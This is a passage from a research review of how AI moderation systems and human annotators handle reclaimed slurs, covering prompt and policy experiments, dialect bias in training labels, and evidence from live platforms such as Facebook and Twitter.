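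The models also had to name the context of each slur, and most of them improved at this. Gemma 2 went from 25% correct to 41%, and GPT-4o from 35% to 40%. WildChat fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight contexts, because it began to use only three of them. Despite its overall improvement, Gemma 2 fell from 41% to 23% on the b-word.

The models' written explanations changed more uniformly. With the basic prompt, they mentioned features of the post such as emoji and hashtags, or described a use as affectionate or playful. With the fuller prompt, they repeated the prompt's wording, including "pride", "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory", also from the fuller prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was derogatory, presumably because the models wrote that the post was not reclamatory.

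Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. That is plausible, but word counts are limited evidence of how a model decides, because a human moderator who had just read a policy would probably also use its words, whether or not they understood it.

### ShieldGemma's improvement

ShieldGemma doesn't write explanations, so the researchers instead added a clause to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

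The clause lowered the average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned to reclaimed posts by 0.13, but it also lowered the average for derogatory posts by 0.06. Suppose a greeting scored 0.58 and an insult scored 0.55 without the clause. If the clause lowers both scores by 0.10, both posts fall below the threshold of 0.5 and stay up. The greeting is now handled correctly, but the insult is missed and still scores lower than the greeting. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would have had the same effect.

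F1 rewards such a shift because about 59% of the posts are reclaimed. Imagine a program that never reads the posts and calls a random share $q$ of them reclaimed. On average its precision is 0.59 and its recall is $q$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59q}{0.59+q}.$$

The program's F1 is 0.45 if it labels 36% of the posts as reclaimed and 0.64 if it labels 70% as reclaimed, so it could match ShieldGemma's improvement exactly without using any information about slurs. If it labeled every post as reclaimed, its F1 would be 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's score with the added clause.

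The results for individual slurs show the same pattern. For the n-word, the clause lowered scores by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, which has almost the same effect as moving the threshold. Yet F1 for the n-word rose by 0.29, compared with 0.19 overall. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

Some real improvement may still have occurred, since the overall reduction was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. Chance and Chang slightly overstate the case when they call the shift uniform. The difference must come either from the f-slur posts or from the mix of reclaimed and derogatory posts for each slur. Comparing AUC before and after the change would help settle the matter, because moving a threshold cannot change AUC.

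A platform might want the clause even if it only shifts the scores. If wrongful removals are worse than missed insults, a more lenient system could do less harm overall. The clause might also be more precise than a higher threshold, which would let through more hateful posts of every kind. The test could not show whether the clause affects only posts with slurs, because every post in it contained one.

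### What the prompts said about the author

The annotators answered the reclamation question assuming that the author was in-group. The basic prompt did not mention the author. The fuller prompt instructed the model to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word.

With the basic prompt, the models and the annotators were therefore answering different questions. A model's output that labeled a greeting with the n-word as an insult may have reflected an assumption that the author was white, and the annotators might have agreed under the same assumption. Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's output with what annotators would report as hate speech. Except for the b-word, the output generally matched annotators' answers better for out-group authors than for in-group authors.

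The fuller prompt added both the definitions and the statement about the author, so we can't tell which of them improved the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2. In the QueerReclaimLex experiment, stating the author's identity made almost no difference to Llama 2's results until the prompt also included worked examples. Chance and Chang did not try worked examples, and they acknowledge that other approaches might produce different results. Their test of one fuller prompt and one policy clause does not establish their broader claim that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgment this task requires.

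ShieldGemma's added clause, as the paper describes it, included no information about who wrote the post. Without information about whether the speaker is in-group, a system has little basis for treating a greeting differently from an identical taunt, which may be why ShieldGemma became more lenient towards both.

### OpenAI's moderation model

*Policy Over Purpose* describes Omni-Moderation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one description, the system returns probabilities for fixed categories such as hate and harassment, as OpenAI's moderation service does. In the other, it follows the researchers' prompt, chooses between "reclaimed" and "derogatory", and writes an explanation, which a service that returns only scores could not do. Another language model may have produced the verdicts and explanations, but the paper does not mention one.

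The verdicts attributed to Omni-Moderation, including its improvement with the fuller prompt, depend on the prompt, so they are weak evidence about the service that OpenAI's customers use. The category scores are easier to interpret because the prompt doesn't affect them. Many posts that annotators considered reclaimed received high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts with the b-word received hate scores near zero.

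This affects one of the main comparisons in the audit. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the fuller prompt, were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed". If the Omni-Moderation result really came from a general language model, no system built for moderation did better than even this simple program.

### Newer models

The systems in this audit date from around 2024, and companies have since released much stronger language models. These models could make fewer mistakes on posts that contain enough evidence of the writer's intent, such as a clear statement of pride, but they may improve less on a greeting worded like a taunt.

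The nearest comparison with newer systems is the September 2026 run of HateCheck, in which GLM-5.3-Flash handled reclaimed uses of the n-word better than the 2020 version of Perspective had. Those results can't be compared directly with a kappa from Chance and Chang's posts, which are messier than HateCheck's sentences and have less certain labels. Running the 300 posts through current models would show how much has changed, especially if some prompts added only the definitions and others only the statement about the author.

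## Labelling studies: how annotators judge in-group speech and what models learn from them

In an audit, a flag on a reclaimed slur counts as wrong when it disagrees with human labels. If annotators misread in-group speech, a classifier trained on their labels can repeat their mistakes and still score well, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

The standard explanation for misread slurs is that classifiers learn the mistake from human labels. Researchers search for posts containing listed words, remove the author and thread, and pay strangers to judge the remaining text. If the strangers mark friendly greetings containing a listed word as offensive, the classifier learns to treat that word as a sign of abuse. Two papers from 2019 supplied the main evidence for this explanation. Both studied the speech of Black Twitter users in general, not just reclaimed slurs.

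### Black English and the label "offensive"

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined the two collections of tweets later used to train HateCheck's BERT models. Crowd workers had labelled both the Davidson collection, which has about 25,000 tweets, and the Founta collection, which has about 100,000. The researchers used a program that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people.

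These estimates correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson tweets (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta tweets (0.35). Their correlation with "hate speech" in the Davidson tweets was slightly negative (-0.06). The workers who labelled the Davidson tweets therefore seem to have associated the dialect with rudeness more than with hatred, and the damage depends on what a platform does with posts it considers rude but not hateful.

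The correlation between dialect and labels doesn't prove that the workers were wrong, because some of it would exist even if every label were fair. The Davidson tweets came from a search for terms in a dictionary of hate speech, which favoured Black English tweets containing words such as the n-word and b-word. The program that detects the dialect also relies on typical words, including the n-word.

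Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive Black English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. For the one trained on the Founta tweets, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on Black English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). If $s$ is the share of Black English tweets that annotators had not called offensive, wrongly flagging 46.3% of them can't produce more than the total error of 5.7%:

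$$0.463s \le 0.057, \quad \text{so } s \le 0.12.$$

Annotators must have labelled at least 88% of these tweets offensive. A classifier that labels almost every tweet offensive will match most of those labels, and most of its mistakes will be on the few harmless tweets.

The same pattern appeared in tweets from outside both collections. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets gave Black English tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The researchers also tested it on tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey, which avoids guessing race from vocabulary. The averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The paper's abstract says that tweets in Black English and tweets by self-reported Black authors are both "up to two times more likely" to be labelled offensive, and *Harm Is Behavioural,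 Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats this, but the figure for self-reported race is closer to one and a half times.

### Telling annotators about the author

To test whether information about a tweet's author changes the labels, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. They could answer "maybe" as well as "yes", and the table shows how often they answered "yes" about tweets in Black English.

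| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race made them significantly less likely to be offended themselves. Since all three groups saw the same tweets, the difference must come from the instructions or from chance differences between the workers in each group. This result gives much better evidence than the correlations do that hiding the author changes the labels.

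The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were better. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful, and some workers may have excused real abuse after learning that the author was probably Black. About 75% of the workers who reported their race were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that such hints can sometimes feed annotators' biases. The experiment also measured only labels, not how much a classifier trained on the new ones would improve.

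### Five training sets and two words

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem extended beyond two collections. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections and ran each classifier on new tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier flagged under one of its labels.

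| Training tweets | Who labelled them | Flagged as | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The researchers then looked only at tweets containing the n-word without the final r. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets labelled about 99% of these hateful or offensive, whether the author's language was Black-aligned or white-aligned. The one trained on the Founta tweets also flagged nearly all of them. These results are the clearest sign in either paper that the classifiers had learned to treat the word itself as abuse.

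The choice between the two labels varied slightly between the two groups of tweets. The first classifier labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets with the n-word hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, so it had learned a weak signal of who was speaking and used it in the right direction. The Founta classifier showed the opposite pattern for the b-word, labelling 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

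These figures also help to estimate how much of the racial gap comes from the n-word. The word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. For the Davidson classifier's hate speech label, tweets with the word therefore added about

$$2.25 \times 0.578 - 0.15 \times 0.645 \approx 1.2$$

percentage points to a total gap of 3.0, or about 40%. For the much more common label "offensive", tweets with the n-word or b-word account for only about a fifth of the gap. A classifier that handled both words perfectly would still have flagged Black-aligned tweets far more often, presumably because of other features of the dialect or other swear words.

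Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so the gaps don't prove that the extra flags were mistakes. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the two groups may differ in how often they write abuse. They still consider bias the better explanation, partly because white users direct a lot of racist speech at Black people, which should have pushed the hate speech figures the other way.

### Who does the labelling

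*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research showing that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk, and that annotators unfamiliar with the dialect are more likely to label it racist. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether this affected the labels.

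Besides unfamiliarity, annotators' own beliefs are linked to how they rate toxicity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), as summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate Black English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than those of annotators who scored low on the scale. This may help explain why InternetLab found low scores for politely worded racism, but it doesn't show that people with racist beliefs labelled Perspective's training data.

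Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have similar biases to crowd workers, since the classifier trained on activists' labels also flagged Black-aligned tweets about twice as often as White-aligned ones. I find this unconvincing because the activists labelled tweets that an earlier project had collected by keyword, and a skewed selection could produce the gap even if every label were right.

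Later studies also found a link between dialect and labels. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found topics in the Founta tweets that were associated with Black English and unusually likely to be labelled "abusive". Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of the dialect, which substantially reduced its false positives on Black English with little loss in overall performance. The reduction supports the view that such classifiers were using the dialect as a shortcut.

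The explanation fits newer systems less well. A language model that reads a policy in its prompt may not have learned from these tweets, although it may have picked up similar associations from other data. Researchers still need labels to test the model, so annotators' judgments matter even when they are no longer used to train it.

### Giving reclaimed use its own label

Annotators who can only choose between "offensive" and "not offensive" cannot record that a slur is reclaimed. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths therefore added a label for reclaimed use in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (2020). They collected 40,000 Reddit comments containing the f-slur, the n-word or the t-slur, deliberately including forums that support the targeted groups. Annotators labelled each comment as derogatory use, reclaimed use (called "appropriative" in the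 paper), other non-derogatory use such as quotation or counter-speech, or a homonym such as "tranny" for a car's transmission.

The researchers chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants to get a mix of ethnicities, genders and sexualities, and trained them over two days. They paired annotators who differed as much as possible. The pairs agreed on 78.6% of comments, with a kappa of 0.60, which is respectable for this kind of work.

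Only 553 of the 39,811 usable comments were labelled as reclaimed use, and the two annotators had disagreed about 68% of those, compared with 9% of the derogatory comments. Kurrek and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves, so about 375 of these labels depend on their own decision. A classifier could learn derogatory use from this data much more reliably than reclaimed use.

For the n-word, only about 20 comments counted as reclaimed. This is weak evidence of how often Black Reddit users reclaim the word, because the researchers searched for the spelling with the final r, and in-group speakers mostly use the other spelling. The guidelines also class self-deprecation as derogatory. An annotator following them might have had trouble labelling the drag performer's description of themself as a "faggy martyr", which is both proud and self-mocking.

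To see what annotators were missing, the researchers relabelled 100 comments originally labelled derogatory, all from a forum where trans people parody discussions of trans issues. This time they could read each commenter's history and the whole thread, and 44 of their labels differed from the originals. One commenter who joked about being stuck in "[t-slur] reality" turned out to be trans. A satirical forum is probably close to the worst case, so 44% is not an error rate for the whole collection. But the original annotators were trained and diverse, and many belonged to targeted groups, so it is hard to blame all the mislabelling on carelessness or on annotators being outsiders.

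Kurrek and colleagues also ran 100 comments of each kind through Perspective. Reclaimed comments scored about as high as derogatory ones, and one whose writer proudly calls themself a t-slur freak scored above 0.93. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) used the same collection because each comment comes with the name of its forum, which gives a classifier some information about the audience.

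### Twenty-one community annotators

If strangers lack the knowledge to judge in-group speech, researchers can ask members of the group instead. Chance and colleagues did this for the IYKYK collection of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Members of the LGBTQ community judged posts containing the f-slur, Black annotators judged those containing the n-word, and women judged those containing the b-word. The annotators saw only the text. The researchers gave them no training because they wanted the annotators' own views.

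Of 54 volunteers, 21 finished. The paper is inconsistent about how many of them labelled each slur. One sentence gives nine annotators for the f-slur and six for the b-word, but the tables contain 600 answers per question for the f-slur and 900 for the b-word. Since each annotator labelled 100 posts, six people must have labelled the f-slur, nine the b-word and six the n-word.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for several questions, then the share of answers in favour of a moderation model reporting the post as hate speech.

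| | F-slur | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all questions | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Agreement: is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Agreement: pride, insular or neither? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Agreement: report an in-group author? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement: report an out-group author? | 0.24 | -0.06 | 0.25 |
| Would report an in-group author | 29% | 24% | 41% |
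| Would report an out-group author | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The first row shows the paper's headline figures, which are roughly averages over seven questions. Annotators barely agreed on one of these, an optional question about secondary context. Even the highest agreement, on whether the b-word was derogatory, is far below the 0.80 that the researchers treat as high.

Alpha is easier to understand when converted to a rate of agreement. When annotators imagined a Black author using the n-word, two chosen at random gave the same answer about reporting roughly 70% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 63%, because most answers were "no". When they imagined an author who wasn't Black, two annotators agreed only about 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

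Changing the author's identity from in-group to out-group roughly doubled the share of answers that favoured reporting them for the f-slur and the n-word. The effect was smaller for the b-word, which people of all genders use casually. Yet about a quarter of the answers about Black authors favoured reporting them for the n-word, and almost half of the answers about other authors opposed reporting them for it.

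That last result is surprising if outsiders have no licence to use the word. One possible reason is that the question asked whether a model should report the post as hate speech, a stricter test than whether the author did something wrong. An annotator who dislikes automated moderation might answer "no" about a post they find disgusting. Others may have found it hard to imagine a white author behind a post that sounded like a Black friend talking.

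Annotators were more likely to change their minds about reporting a post when they saw pride reclamation in it. For the f-slur, the probability of a change was 42 percentage points higher than for posts they considered not reclaimed. The paper's table marks this difference as statistically significant, but according to its text none of these results are, so the exact size deserves little weight.

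### Perspective's assumed author

Chance and colleagues compared each post's identity attack score from Perspective with the share of annotators who would report it. Across all 300 posts, the average difference was 0.30 when annotators assumed an in-group author and 0.22 when they assumed an out-group one. The researchers conclude that Perspective is calibrated as if the posts' authors were out-group members.

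Nearly all of that difference came from the n-word, for which the average gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group authors. For the f-slur the gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the in-group answers (a gap of 0.18, against 0.22 for out-group).

Perspective seems to have given the n-word a high score wherever it appeared, and it never scored a post containing the word below 0.40. These scores happened to be close to the annotators' answers about outsiders but were much too high for Black authors. The close fit doesn't mean that Perspective recognised how outsiders use the word, because the annotators' answers about outsiders were so nearly random that a program giving every one of these posts a score of 0.54 would have had an average gap of about 0.15.

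### Reasons for disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagreed because they lacked background facts. One annotator read a joke that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*. Another thought it was nonsense, and they gave the post opposite labels. Several f-slur posts were about cigarettes, and some b-word posts were about dogs. One annotator did not feel comfortable labelling b-word posts that also contained slurs or identity words for groups they didn't belong to.

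The researchers interviewed seven of the annotators, and some of the difficulties they described would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur and saw it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men, whereas the study counts all LGBTQ people as the in-group for that slur. This made "in-group author" ambiguous for the interviewee, who also wondered whether removing a post that hurts one reader is worth the harm to the people who were using the word for their own purposes.

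Interviewees' backgrounds also affected how they understood slurs. One who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs, such as the f-slur, more often than the n-word. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it mainly as a misogynistic insult and encountered reclaimed uses later, through college, social media and friends. They also thought older people mostly use it as an insult, while younger people are more likely to reclaim it. Two women of different ages or nationalities could therefore disagree about the same post even if each read it correctly by her own community's standards.

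Showing annotators the thread would resolve their disagreement about the cigarettes example and probably the lemonade one. It would help much less when two gay men both understand a joke but differ over whether they want to see the word. The study can't show how common each kind of disagreement is, because its annotators never saw the threads.

### The missing answer key

Suppose six gay men read a greeting that contains the f-slur, and two of them would report it. If the majority decides, software should leave the greeting up, but if the platform wants to protect anyone who objects, software should remove it. The labels don't determine which rule to use, so someone has to choose one before a decision about the greeting can be called a misclassification.

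The rule for combining annotators' judgments can reverse the verdict on a real system. Chance and colleagues calculated the distance between Perspective's output and the annotators' judgments on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For the n-word with an in-group author, the distance was 0.27 if one objection was enough to call a post hateful, and 0.74 if a majority had to object. Perspective's scores were the same in both cases, but they look tolerable only under the first rule.

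The problem also weakens the audit that reused these posts. Chance and Chang used a majority vote to decide which posts were reclaimed, but agreement on the n-word was -0.025 when pride and insular reclamation were merged. If six annotators agree no more often than they would by answering at random, their majority vote is mostly random too, and even an excellent moderator would have a kappa near zero when compared with it.

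Some removals would still count as errors unless a platform adopted a very strict rule. Perspective's score for a post exclaiming that "this n-word DOUBLED DOWN????" was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if its author were in-group. Scores cannot exceed 1, so at most one of the six annotators can have wanted it reported in that case. The same is true of a post about smoking 20 f-slurs at once.

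Researchers could report results separately for posts on which nearly all in-group members agree and posts on which they are split. A system that fails on the first kind is misreading people. On the second kind, researchers can still measure how many members would be unhappy with each decision, but that is closer to polling opinion than testing accuracy. QueerReclaimLex has only two annotators per text, too few to separate these kinds of posts well, because two people can agree by chance.

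### The case for in-group annotators

Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group annotation is not enough to produce reliable labels. Their results support this, at least for small groups judging isolated posts. But no outsiders labelled the same posts, so the results don't show whether in-group annotators do better than outsiders. If outsiders had marked every slur as hateful, they might have agreed with one another much more, but that kind of agreement is what produced the biased training sets.

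It therefore still makes sense to ask members, who are more likely to know the dialect and the customs. Perspective scored one of the posts, a paraphrase of a song by the rapper Noname, as an attack on Black people. Members also have a claim to be heard regardless of accuracy, because their posts are removed and the slurs target them.

Training might produce more agreement. Kurrek's annotators reached a kappa of 0.60 after two days of practice and discussion, though their task included many easy comments and they still disagreed about most reclaimed ones. Training also teaches annotators to apply the researchers' definitions, so some of the extra agreement may come from annotators setting aside their own views. That is acceptable if a platform wants its written policy applied consistently, but unhelpful if it wants to know what the community thinks.

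The sample is the weakest part of the IYKYK study. Chance and colleagues recruited through three networks for people who work on artificial intelligence (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML), partly because these people already understand content moderation. They don't claim that the results apply to anyone else. More than half of the volunteers dropped out, and those who stayed may have had stronger opinions or a higher tolerance for offensive material.

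The direction of this bias is unclear. AI researchers have similar educations, so a broader sample might disagree more. But the networks are international and some annotators spoke English as a second language, so six Black Americans from the same city might have agreed more about the n-word than these six did. One unusual person in a group of six also has a large effect on every figure. The percentages in favour of reporting are therefore poor estimates of what Black, LGBTQ or female social media users want.

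The sample is much less of a problem for the claim that members disagree, since a few people who disagree are enough to show that members don't always give the same answer. But a platform would need to know how often members disagree about the posts it handles when they can see the thread and the author's profile, and a study of 21 volunteers reading isolated sentences can't show that.

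## Removals on live platforms: company data, field studies and users' reports

None of the tests and labelling studies involved removing real posts. To measure how much permissible speech is lost, a researcher would need to know how many permissible posts with reclaimed slurs appeared on a platform and how many of them the platform removed. Outsiders don't have these numbers, so they have to rely on leaked documents, changes in how people write, and users' reports of posts and accounts that disappeared.

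### Facebook's research on the worst hate speech

By December 2019, a team at Facebook had spent two years studying which hate speech users found most harmful and whether the company's software caught it. Staff called this Project WoW, short for "worst of the worst". The Washington Post described the project in a 2021 article based on internal documents it had obtained.

The team asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The researchers expected objections from executives, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who gave much the same answers.

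In 2019, 55% of the content that Facebook users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. Facebook's software mostly caught other content. According to a document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt, disgust or a claim of inferiority about white people and men.

The researchers traced this mismatch partly to Facebook's "race-blind" rules, which treated hate speech the same regardless of which group it targeted. The software also concentrated on comments such as "men are pigs", which were very common. Facebook had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't easily tell when members of a community were using them positively or colloquially.

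Facebook knew about the problem with reclaimed slurs and accepted more under-moderation to avoid it. Black and gay users' greetings that used these words were more likely to stay up, but those users also saw more slurs aimed at them. Test results alone therefore don't show what a platform removes, since a classifier that misreads the f-slur won't delete posts over it if the company has barred it from acting on that word. The article doesn't list the slurs that Facebook exempted.

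For years, Black Facebook users said that the company's software mistook their posts about racism for hate speech and locked their accounts, which they called "Facebook jail". Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, recalled that Facebook denied this and asked him for data. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, also reported that Facebook's race-blind practices had led it to delete innocuous posts by people of color.

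The published figures from Project WoW mostly cover which hate speech the software found and which it left up, and they don't measure those deletions. They therefore support the complaint about under-moderation much better than the one about wrongful removal. Some of the deletions may not have been classifier errors. The race-blind rules forbade a Black woman from writing that white people disgusted her, for example, and a more accurate classifier would have removed more posts like that.

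The team proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech only if it attacked Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people, the five groups for which users had rated such attacks most severe. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report anything else to moderators. In February 2020, Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan. Three people familiar with the decision told the Post the executives thought it protected too few groups. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object. A Facebook spokesman said the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of other hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior.

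The executives did adopt one part, and the software stopped automatically deleting content directed at white people, Americans and men. That probably kept some angry posts about racism and sexism from being deleted. The rejected part might have led to more deletions of reclaimed slurs. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that the "worst of the worst" included slurs against Black and LGBTQ people. Software that deleted more of those slurs would also have deleted more greetings that used the same words, unless it could distinguish the two.

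### Twitter's switch to machine moderation

In 2020, when the pandemic kept moderators at home, Twitter handed much of their work to software. Jonathan Gomez Martinez and Ramnath Chellappa of Emory University treated the switch as a natural experiment, a change in people's circumstances that the researchers did not cause. If the software misread reclaimed slurs, fewer of them should have appeared in LGBTQ users' posts after the switch.

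*Is AI Censoring Us?*, an article from Goizueta Business School, summarises a study by the school's own researchers. They collected 1.8 million tweets and 2.0 million replies from January to May 2020, written by 2,751 users, 1,224 of whom identified as LGBTQ+ in their Twitter bios. The researchers measured friendly teasing and toxic language with tools that, according to the article, Twitter's own moderators used. LGBTQ users' use of reclaimed language fell by 27% while machine moderation was in effect.

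Of the evidence from live platforms, this comes closest to measuring reclaimed slurs. The main difficulty is that the pandemic arrived at the same time as the software, so their effects are hard to separate. Gay bars closed and drag shows stopped, which removed much of what people had been joking about. Many people were also ill, frightened or out of work, and may have been less inclined to call a friend the b-word.

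The other 1,527 users can help here, because they went through the same pandemic. Researchers often handle such cases with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $L$ is how often LGBTQ users use the words and $O$ is how often the other users do. In an invented example, LGBTQ users go from 100 uses per 1,000 tweets to 73, while the other users go from 40 to 36. The drops are 27 and 4, so the estimated extra loss for LGBTQ users is 23 uses per 1,000 tweets.

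If the others had instead gone from 40 to about 29, both groups would have cut back by 27%. The software would then have affected LGBTQ users no more than the others in percentage terms, but the formula would still give an extra loss of about 16 uses. Goizueta Business School reports the 27% for LGBTQ users but no matching figure for the others, so the percentage alone can't show that LGBTQ users were affected more.

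Even a large gap between the groups might not be due to the switch. The comparison assumes that both groups' language would otherwise have changed in the same way, but the closure of gay bars probably affected LGBTQ users' conversations more than other people's. A rebound in reclaimed language when human moderators returned would be much stronger evidence, because the pandemic didn't end at the same time. The article describes data that also cover the period after the switch, but it mentions no rebound.

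The 27% also isn't a removal rate, because Twitter's research interface returned only tweets that were still online when researchers collected them. Twitter or the writer may have deleted a missing greeting, or nobody may have written it. Chellappa favors the last explanation, since he describes these users' language as becoming "more vanilla". People who censor themselves after seeing a friend punished lose speech too, and a few removals could lead users to hold back many more greetings than the software acted on. But the article gives no count of removals or warnings, so it is hard to know what the users were reacting to.

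The article's examples of reclaimed language are "queer" and the b-word, which LGBTQ people sometimes also use as a plain insult. If the measure counted some of those insults, part of the decline could be a drop in real hostility, which is what Twitter wanted.

### Removals that users describe

Surveys can reach people whose posts have already been removed. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, asked social media users about removals of their content and accounts. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported removals more often than other respondents did.

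The three groups lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives reported losing posts that were offensive or allegedly so, misinformation, claims about Covid, and hate speech. Much of this content broke the sites' rules. Transgender respondents often lost posts labelled as adult content despite following the site's guidelines, posts about trans or queer issues, and posts that criticised a dominant group such as men or white people. Black respondents mostly lost posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers concluded that many of the trans and Black respondents' posts either followed the rules or fell into gray areas.

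The survey shows why counting removals isn't enough. If two groups each lose ten posts but only one group broke the rules, a platform that tries to equalise the totals is targeting the wrong measure. However, the survey relies on people's memories and descriptions of what was removed. Few people describe their own post as hate speech, and someone who believes a site is biased against them may remember removals better.

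Reclaimed slurs are not among the main kinds of lost content in that survey, though broader categories may include some, since a post about queer issues can contain the f-slur. The respondents' losses look more like the false positives on identity words and counter-speech in the audits of commercial services than like friendly greetings misread as abuse. Tech Policy Press also found, in a review of research on censorship by platforms, that when platforms treat people worse because of what they say, marginalised groups bear most of it. It names biased training data and the way companies write their policies as possible causes.

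For *"Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators"*, Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Black creators on TikTok. The creators commonly raised content moderation as a problem, along with harassment, difficulty earning money, and the feeling that TikTok's algorithms treated their videos unfairly. Twelve interviews can't show how often TikTok removes Black creators' videos, but they are better evidence of how creators experience moderation that TikTok doesn't explain. A creator whose video gets few views can't tell whether TikTok has restricted it or people didn't like it. *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice* (2021) similarly argues that platforms remove Black women's posts abruptly and silently.

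Platforms' silence also encourages people to guess at the rules. *Is queer a slur?* (PinkNews, 2018) reports that many Twitter users protested that year because they believed the site was blocking the word "queer". Someone who believes this can drop the word, respell it or post in private. Respelling can work, because small changes to the characters of a reclaimed slur can lower its toxicity score. But abusers learn the same trick from it, and people who search for the ordinary spelling are less likely to find the posts. Researchers who count slurs by their usual spelling will miss these posts too, and may wrongly conclude that people have stopped using the word.

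Performers can lose money as well as posts. The Philadelphia Gay News interviewed drag performers who had lost access to accounts they used for work. Instagram permanently deleted Scarlet St. Cartier's account after someone reported a video for "adult sexual solicitation". She said the video showed her lifting a long gown to reveal her ankles. She lost 1,200 followers she had gained over two years. While the accounts of another performer, Heavens 2 Betsy, were down, at least five people tried and failed to reach her, including a producer who wanted to book her. A third, Eric Jaffe, said she lost more than $20,000 after the ticketing site Eventbrite froze sales for a queer musical.

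Only Heavens 2 Betsy's case clearly involved the wording of a post, a crude joke about unsolicited nude photos that contained no slur. The cases show how much harm a wrongful removal can do, which matters for setting a threshold, but they don't help estimate how often classifiers misread slurs.

### Meta waits for reports

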